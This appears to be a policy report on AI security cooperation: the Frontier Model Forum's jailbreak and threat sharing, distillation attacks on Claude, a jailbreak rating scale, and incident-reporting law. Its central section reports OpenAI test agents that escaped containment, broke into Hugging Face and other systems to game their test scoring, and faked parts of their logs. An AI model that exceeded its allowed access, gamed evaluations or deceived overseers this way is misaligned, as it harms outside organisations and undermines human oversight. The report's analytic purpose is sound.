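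Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the department can tell contractors in writing to remove Claude from the work they do for it, and can ask them to certify that they have. Cloud providers that sell to the department therefore need to know which of their products use Claude, directly or indirectly.

The ruling could also make cloud providers more reluctant to enforce safety rules against the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a provider that threatens to cut off the government over unpaid bills might itself become a supply-chain risk. The same question arises if a provider suspends an agency for breaking a developer's use policy. The provider would risk its other government contracts to enforce another company's rules.

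## 2023 to 2026: sharing threat information and restricted models among companies

A developer's contract with its cloud provider sets out who watches for misuse, but competing developers usually have no such contract with each other. If OpenAI discovers a prompt that gets past its safeguards, the same prompt may work on Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, but OpenAI has no general duty to warn either company. The Frontier Model Forum is the main attempt to make such warnings routine.

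### How the Forum grew

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), they wanted it to promote safety research, independent evaluations and best practices, and they invited other companies to join. In their founding statement, they defined a frontier model as one more capable than the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this meant a company could qualify only by building a model better than any already available.

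Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum later published fuller requirements on its *Membership* page. A company must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks these models pose, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and support outside evaluations and research. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

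These requirements give members some reason to trust each other with sensitive information. They also keep out developers with weak safety practices, whose models may most need the fixes that members share.

The member companies control the Frontier Model Forum closely. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board of six people, one from each member company, and operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. That is small for a body whose members spend billions of dollars on computing, though the companies' own staff do most of the technical work on shared threats.

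### The agreement of March 2025

For its first year and a half, the Forum mainly published guidance on testing and security. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information that they would not normally publish.

| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), or corrupted training data |
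| Threats | Groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or can act dangerously by itself |

The agreement also limits what the recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems.

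If Google sent the other members 200 prompts that trick Gemini into helping with cyberattacks, Anthropic could test them on Claude, train Claude to refuse them and set its monitoring software to look for similar ones. It would not be permitted to use them to improve Claude's general programming ability or to advertise that Gemini is less safe.

The limits on use help protect the sender's intellectual property. A company can describe a flaw without handing over its model or explaining its training methods, and the recipient cannot turn the description into a product. The Forum says it has also built legal and technical systems that keep the exchanges confidential and comply with competition law. The narrow scope also helps with competition law, since prices, sales and release plans do not obviously fit any of the three categories.

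However, a private agreement cannot change the law. In June, more than a year after the members signed, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that companies still needed clearer guidance on what they may share under competition and export-control law (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

### What members have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said the sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

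Neither statement includes any counts. An outsider cannot tell how many flaws the members shared, how quickly they fixed them or whether all six contributed. The agreement would be working very differently if one company supplied 290 of 300 reports than if each company supplied 50.

The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret. It could still publish the number of reports, the share that led to a change and the typical time from warning to fix without helping attackers. Until it does, its account is plausible but relies on claims by the companies it represents.

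It is also unclear how many companies outside the Forum have benefited. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build secure channels to governments where needed. In May it was still working to expand the agreement to other developers and exploring what it might share with governments. Meserole named the same six members in June. The Forum's *Publications* list showed no new member or government channel as of September. The Forum does not appear to have carried out either plan, though it could be running a small, unannounced pilot.

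Governments receive some of this information directly, since several developers have their own agreements with the US testing centre, CAISI. In July 2025, the Trump administration also proposed a centre where AI companies would exchange threat information with each other and the government. But an official at the US cybersecurity agency said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for creating it, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a tough policy towards China.

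Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because trust takes time to build. He runs one of those channels, so his advice also suits his organisation. The advice is sensible for the six members but does little for a developer or hospital without access to the existing channels.

### Distillation as a test of sharing

The best-documented subject of this sharing is distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Someone who wants to distil a competitor's model sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student can also generate its own answers and have the teacher grade them. Neither method requires stealing the teacher's parameters.

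Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of carrying out distillation attacks on Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
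| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of software tools and interpretation of images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the companies had bought access from proxy services, which open accounts under false pretences and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service opened another.

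Individual requests revealed little, because a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as thousands of real customers do. The average account did not stand out either, since 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is only about 670 each. Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing that many accounts were sending very similar requests at coordinated times, sometimes with shared payment methods.

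### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

A proxy service can open accounts at several developers as easily as at one. Suppose it opens 150 accounts at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and pays for all 450 with the same few cards. If each company investigates only groups of more than 200 linked accounts, none will investigate these. If the three compared coded versions of the card numbers, they would find a single group of 450 accounts.

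Anthropic said the proxy services also sent requests through other companies' clouds, where it may not receive the prompts. Amazon might notice a repeated request on Bedrock without knowing that Anthropic had just closed hundreds of accounts for sending the same one.

Anthropic identified the people behind the campaigns mainly through internet addresses and other technical records. In some cases, other companies helped by confirming that they had seen the same behavior from the same people. Anthropic said it was now passing technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

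In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information about distillation through the Forum. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it is credible because Anthropic had already described similar exchanges. It does not show how many accounts the companies closed as a result.

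Companies also need to share warnings about distillation quickly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Monthly meetings between companies would be far too slow to stop a distiller that reacts this fast.

### Safety or commercial protection

The safety argument against distillation is that it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. A distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out every refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published the same day as Anthropic's accusations, warned that a student model could learn advanced programming but little of the original model's safety training. If the student model's developer releases its weights openly, criminals can use it with no company monitoring them.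 Anthropic also feared that Chinese developers would supply such models to the country's military and intelligence services.

US officials estimate that this kind of distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Anthropic also had a political interest in the accusations, which it used to argue for controls on chip exports to China, as Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out in an account of the dispute.

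Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, makes the most careful case against treating distillation mainly as a danger. He rejects the word "theft" because distillers receive the same kind of output as any paying customer, and American copyright, patent and trade-secret law probably does not protect that output. Distillation is also common among American companies. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

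Sokhansanj also doubts that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet its models are among the strongest in China. This is a good reason not to assume that more exchanges produce a better copy, but it does not settle how much distillation helped. Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, and OpenAI and Microsoft had earlier accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models too. A small number of well-chosen answers might also improve a model considerably.

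Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by training two copies of the same model, only one of them on a frontier model's answers, and comparing how well each performs dangerous tasks and how often it refuses them. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study these questions, and whether existing open-weight models already give attackers the same help.

The case for sharing depends on what the companies share. Sokhansanj supports exchanging information about fraudulent accounts and proxy services, with legal protection from competition claims, because the deception is harmful whatever the distiller's purpose. He opposes giving developers new property rights over their models' answers, which would mostly protect them from competitors. This distinction is sensible. Bloomberg described an effort against Chinese companies in particular, whereas a programme concerned only with safety would apply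 equally to an American developer that distilled a rival's model and left out the safeguards.

### Rating jailbreaks on a common scale

In autumn 2026 the Forum published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A company that receives 200 jailbreaks can use the ratings to decide which to fix first. The framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate flaws in ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

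| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must keep guiding the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
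| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood results to give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum for the rating.

Without these bounds, simply adding the scores would produce strange results. A jailbreak that anyone could find and use for many purposes, but that offered nothing new, would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. One that unlocked the model's full hacking ability but was narrower and harder to use might score only 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, though it is clearly more worrying. The ceiling prevents the first from being rated high just because it is popular, and the floor prevents the second from being rated low just because few people know about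 it.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find flaws in one type of website software. The jailbroken model does this somewhat better than free scanning tools but much worse than the same model without safeguards, so the jailbreak's capability gain is 1. It works on several products of that type and for no other task, which suggests a scope of 1. The user needs to know the subject and correct the model now and then, so ease of deployment is also 1. Someone has posted the method on a public forum, so ease of discovery is 3.

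Severity is 1 + 1 = 2 and likelihood is 1 + 3 = 4, for a total of 6 out of 12. The low capability gain would still keep the jailbreak out of the highest ratings. If free scanners improve enough over the next year to find the same flaws, the jailbreak's capability gain falls to 0. The total drops by only one point, but the jailbreak no longer gives an attacker anything useful, and the company can handle it through its ordinary security procedures.

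The same jailbreak can therefore get different ratings in different years. Anthropic had illustrated this in its draft scale a few months earlier with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model tricked into finding Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something nobody else had. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. Anthropic's scale also has four components, and scoring stops if the capability gain is zero.

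The Forum's framework could make warnings between companies much easier to use, but two people may score the same jailbreak differently, especially in the middle of the range. Developers also have an incentive to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models. Members could test for both problems by having several companies independently score the same jailbreaks and publishing how often they agreed. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

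### Giving defenders restricted models

Safeguards against hacking also hinder security companies that test their clients' networks by trying to break in. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it set the model to block even ordinary penetration testing of this kind until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. The model also blocked many harmless requests as a precaution.

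Developers have tried to solve this by giving selected defenders a more capable or less restricted model, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic began Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026, using Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack in British government tests.

The first participants included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Participants were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. Several participants that compete with Anthropic got access to its strongest model before most of its customers did.

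Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That figure came from Anthropic's own work before the project began, so it is evidence of the model's abilities rather than the participants' results. The participants later helped Anthropic draft its jailbreak scale.

Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone fixes it. If a volunteer project receives 300 valid reports and can fix 10 flaws a week, it will need 30 weeks to fix them all. Users must then install the updates promptly, because attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the fix. How many flaws are fixed, and how quickly, would therefore be a better measure of Glasswing's success than how many are found.

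OpenAI has relied more on checking who its users are. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, individual security workers can verify their identity and companies can apply for their teams. This can reach far more people than an invitation to a few dozen organisations, but a criminal with a convincing identity can get in more easily.

OpenAI also runs a programme called Daybreak, through which it planned to give more defenders access to GPT-6 Astra with looser restrictions. The public version of Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests. The terms of access matter more for Astra than for earlier models because it was the first that OpenAI placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

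Both approaches work best for organisations that already have security staff. Meserole told Congress that AI-assisted attacks were likely to be especially hard on small, poorly funded operators such as water companies, clinics and local governments. Many of them could not use a powerful hacking model safely even if a developer offered them one. They can still benefit when a large participant fixes software they use, provided they install the update.

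Smaller organisations can also use the work of the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others founded in July 2024 under the standards body OASIS. The coalition publishes guidance and open-source tools for building and running AI systems securely, for example by checking where a model and its software came from. Because this work is public, the coalition is unsuitable for sharing a jailbreak that still works.

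## June to September 2026: AI agents break into outside organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Hugging Face stopped the break-in on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't realise they were its own until 20 July.

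The companies involved had no common channel for warnings of this kind, so cooperation depended on who happened to contact whom and what they thought to ask. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to tell each other about models that can act dangerously by themselves. The other companies drawn into the incident, Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog, are not members.

### What each company could see

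OpenAI had the most complete records. It stored the agents' written reasoning and the messages they sent each other, and its security software monitored the network they ran on. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, attributed only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

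JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and delivers them to other machines. The agents exploited flaws in it that JFrog did not know about. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, so JFrog could not see what happened there and had to rely on OpenAI to report the flaws.

Modal is a cloud provider in New York. One of its customers had put a program online that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal said the agents never got beyond that customer's container, a sealed-off area for running programs, and OpenAI's investigation found the same.

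Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not where they came from. While shutting them out, it recovered some of their logs from the Modal customer's container. These logs became the main source for its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprinted the summary. The agents had reached internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently related to the test. OpenAI later found that the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

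### The timeline

The times below are in UTC and come mainly from Hugging Face's forensic account and the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory | OpenAI had found agents misusing its own copy |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovered | No company is known to have noticed |
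| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face production server | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, as Hugging Face cuts off access | Hugging Face knew of the attack but not its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public knew that an unidentified AI system had done it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Neither company saw the connection |
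| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents misusing its own systems | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Both knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its role | The public knew who was responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its forensic account | Other companies could study the attack in detail |
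| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | Outsiders could read about the agents' reasoning |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives slightly earlier dates, based on a video of a talk that OpenAI gave in August. It lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July and its notice to JFrog under 4 July, while OpenAI's more detailed written report gives 17 July and 6 July.

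The date of the forensic account is less certain. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* both date it to Monday 27 July, but Fortune (2026) dates it to Tuesday 28 July. The cut-off time is also approximate, because the agents may have taken further actions after the last one Hugging Face recovered.

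| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First command on a production server to last recovered action | 46 hours |
| Last recovered action to Hugging Face's disclosure | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 4 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to its public admission | 1 day |
| Last recovered action to the full reports | 44 days |

The 46 hours fell mostly on a weekend. According to noze's figures, the agents took 11,569 of the recovered actions, about two-thirds, on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

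### Seven days from cut-off to attribution

Seven days passed between the cut-off on 13 July and the discovery on 20 July. The delay did little further damage to Hugging Face, which had already locked the agents out and begun replacing its passwords and keys. It harmed OpenAI more, whose agents were still running. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

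The two companies were in contact for three of those days without realising that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer asking about its own data, and apparently nobody compared technical evidence.

On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI's investigators found an account on an outside storage platform where the agents had been leaving files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's copy of Artifactory.

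OpenAI (2026) wrote the next day that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned of the connection to Hugging Face by talking to that company.

It is unclear when Hugging Face found the storage account and the network name. If it had them by 16 July, a confidential message to the large developers might have let OpenAI search its records three days before its own alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack in general terms and included no such identifiers. Publishing them could have tipped off an attacker who was still active, which is a good reason to have a private channel. Hugging Face did report the break-in to law enforcement.

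### Telling JFrog, Modal and the other account holders

OpenAI's notice to JFrog worked comparatively well. Software companies have long had procedures for privately reporting flaws to each other, and OpenAI had already published a policy for doing so. OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July, a day after its staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. JFrog released a fix for all its customers, including many with no connection to AI testing. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) counts eight separate flaws for which JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff.

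JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the episode as a success because OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That timing is roughly right if measured from when Artifactory failed, late on 4 July. But the agents had first exploited the flaw on 26 June, ten days before JFrog heard of it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The quick patch was valuable, but by the next day the agents were getting out through other flaws, which the patch didn't cover because neither company knew about them.

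OpenAI's detailed table of events has no entry for a warning to Modal or its customer. According to Fortune, the public learned of Modal's involvement from Reuters in late July, though Modal said that Hugging Face's account of the attack had named it. By 28 July, 19 days after the agents started using the Modal customer's program, OpenAI had identified four accounts that the agents had used on four outside services during the attack. It was still notifying the services' owners.

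Such delays happen because a developer has to work out from its logs which service an agent reached, whether the agent did any damage and whom to contact. If the service is a cloud provider, the provider may also need to pass the message on to its customer. But a short early warning would let the owner of an exposed account change its password before the developer finishes investigating. A false alarm would do little harm, so developers should probably send a warning before they are certain.

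### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

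On 5 July, after the agents overloaded Artifactory, staff discovered that the agents had administrator access. Staff took the system offline, removed the credentials the agents had been using and rebuilt it. The staff leading the response did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were, although another team had noticed such messages about 40 days earlier.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. The evidence supports Axios, at least for 27 June, when OpenAI's staff understood much of what was happening and let the test continue.

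No agreement between companies could have fixed this, because the information had not yet reached the right people inside OpenAI. The alert of 27 June would have been worth sharing as a warning with other members of the Forum. But the on-call staff did not consider it serious enough to stop a test, so they were very unlikely to send it to five competitors.

Hugging Face might also have benefited from an earlier warning. On 26 May, 46 days before agents entered its production systems, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create files on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but it was a sign that agents could find such credentials and would use them.

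### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack because it had more than 17,000 recorded actions to review. It first sent the logs to frontier models hosted by other companies. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The company estimated that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

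OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its existing programme for verified defenders, only after the attack. A company has little time during an emergency to prove its identity and wait for approval, so these programmes would help more if likely victims enrolled beforehand. It would be sensible to start with hosting sites, cloud providers and the maintainers of widely used software.

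Running its own model also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to give an outside provider a copy of the working credentials in its logs. Hugging Face recommends that, before an attack, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves. This is good advice for companies with the necessary hardware and staff, but a small hospital or charity would probably need to hire someone to do it.

The episode shows that safeguards on hosted models can hinder people the developer does not see. Hugging Face told the providers about this problem, and they might otherwise have counted its blocked requests as successes. The episode does not show that the safeguards are a mistake, as Hugging Face also said. Without them, a criminal could send the same logs and ask for an improved version of the attack.

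### The outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings, and invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

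Hugging Face had inferred from the traces on its servers that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents had already worked out the answers but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange of messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

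The belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Without the transcripts, outsiders might have concluded that protecting the test answers better would have prevented the attack.

The investigation left out much of what matters for cooperation. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the messages agents had exchanged in May, and the damage to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Nobody independent has therefore publicly examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or whether OpenAI could have warned other companies sooner.

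OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

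METR depends on good relationships with developers, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They said this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI extended the investigation twice when METR asked questions or pointed out gaps in the data. This is better access than outsiders have usually had, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily and could refuse next time.

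Soon after OpenAI's first statement, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat the statement sceptically, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model. Hugging Face's evidence and METR's review have since confirmed the main events. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew before 8 July still comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

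### Other break-ins and unsanctioned actions

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, in tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Any incident in April would have happened at least 91 days before the public heard of it. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission encouraged other companies to search their records or publish what they had found.

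Some of the incidents involved evaluations by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. These evaluations included models from more than one developer, a complication absent from the Hugging Face case. If a tester accidentally connects a practice network to the internet and then runs three developers' models on it, all three may attack real companies. The tester is best placed to notice that the attacks share a cause, but a confidentiality agreement with the first developer might stop it from warning the second. The developer and the tester may also each assume that the other will contact the victims. Contracts could name who must warn the victims and let the tester describe its own mistake to all its clients.

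AISI, the British testing institute, provides the only clear rate. In 122 test runs where agents had access to the live internet, it found 19 unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. An unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents would do what OpenAI's did. But AISI also counted the 112 runs in which it found nothing wrong. Without that kind of count, outsiders cannot calculate a rate from a company that publishes only its worst incident.

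The slowest known notice concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent entered a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The closest comparable interval for Hugging Face was nine days, from the agents' entry into its production systems on 11 July to OpenAI's message on 20 July.

Hugging Face may have got an answer quickly because it had detected the break-in and announced it, which gave OpenAI a public report to compare with its own records and a strong reason to look. An organisation that has not noticed an intruder depends entirely on the developer. This explanation is plausible, but two cases with different systems and different kinds of access are not enough to establish it. Whether the law required faster notice in either case is a separate question.

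### The incidents nobody disclosed

Each of these cases became public because a developer, a tester or a victim chose to reveal it. Incidents in which companies cooperated badly are less likely to become public, so it is hard to judge from these cases how well companies usually cooperate.

Public cases could greatly overstate how often victims notice break-ins. Suppose agents break into 50 organisations in a year, and only 10 of the victims notice. All 10 of those cases become public. Developers discover the other 40 from their own logs but disclose only 5. An outsider would know of 15 break-ins and calculate that victims noticed 67 per cent of them, when the true figure for all 50 is 20 per cent. The outsider would also think that victims usually learn what happened, although 35 of the 50 never did.

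The Hugging Face case is good evidence that two companies can identify the source of an attack within hours once they compare the right records, but weak evidence that a developer would come forward if the victim had noticed nothing. By the time OpenAI admitted its role, Hugging Face had announced the break-in, called in the police and found a network name belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI deserves some credit for the speed and detail of its disclosure, but it would have had trouble keeping the matter secret.

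The case was also easier than many future ones might be, because OpenAI was a cooperative, well-known company that had kept its agents' logs. If a criminal group had run an open-weight model on rented chips, Hugging Face would have had nobody to share findings with and would have needed the cloud provider's help. We can't tell from Hugging Face's exchange with OpenAI on 20 July how a cloud provider would have responded.

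METR has tried to build a broader record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. However, most of the incidents METR can count are ones that developers have noticed in their own logs and been willing to share.

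## September to November 2026: who must be told, who investigates and who audits

On 10 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Cal OES receives reports under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. California and the EU define an incident differently.

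### What each law required

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, pointed out. An incident counts if it fits any one of four descriptions:

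- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's trained parameters, causing death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, such as a cyberattack by a model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

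The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception criterion could apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later investigated and found that some had faked parts of their activity logs, but it published this 16 days after the California hearing. The exception for tests probably does not apply, since OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, not deception.

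The requirement that catastrophic risk has increased is harder to meet. A developer often cannot judge whether the risk has increased until it has investigated, and one purpose of a report is to give the government a reason to ask for an investigation. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the break-in does not clearly fit any of these, because "property" seems to mean physical objects. LawAI is a legal research institute that also published Arnold and Llerena's article.

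OpenAI had a stronger reason to report under the EU's Code of Practice, which it has signed. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including those a model causes indirectly, and signatories must submit a first report within five days. The deadline is two days for harm to critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

The table applies the rules to the break-in, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its role.

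| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August |
| Who receives the report? | Cal OES | DIGIT, a new state office | The AI Office |
| Normal deadline | 15 days (4 August) | 72 hours (would have been 23 July) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (25 July) |
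| Did the break-in qualify? | No, according to Cal OES | Probably not, since the definition is the same | Probably, if the code's wider definition applies |

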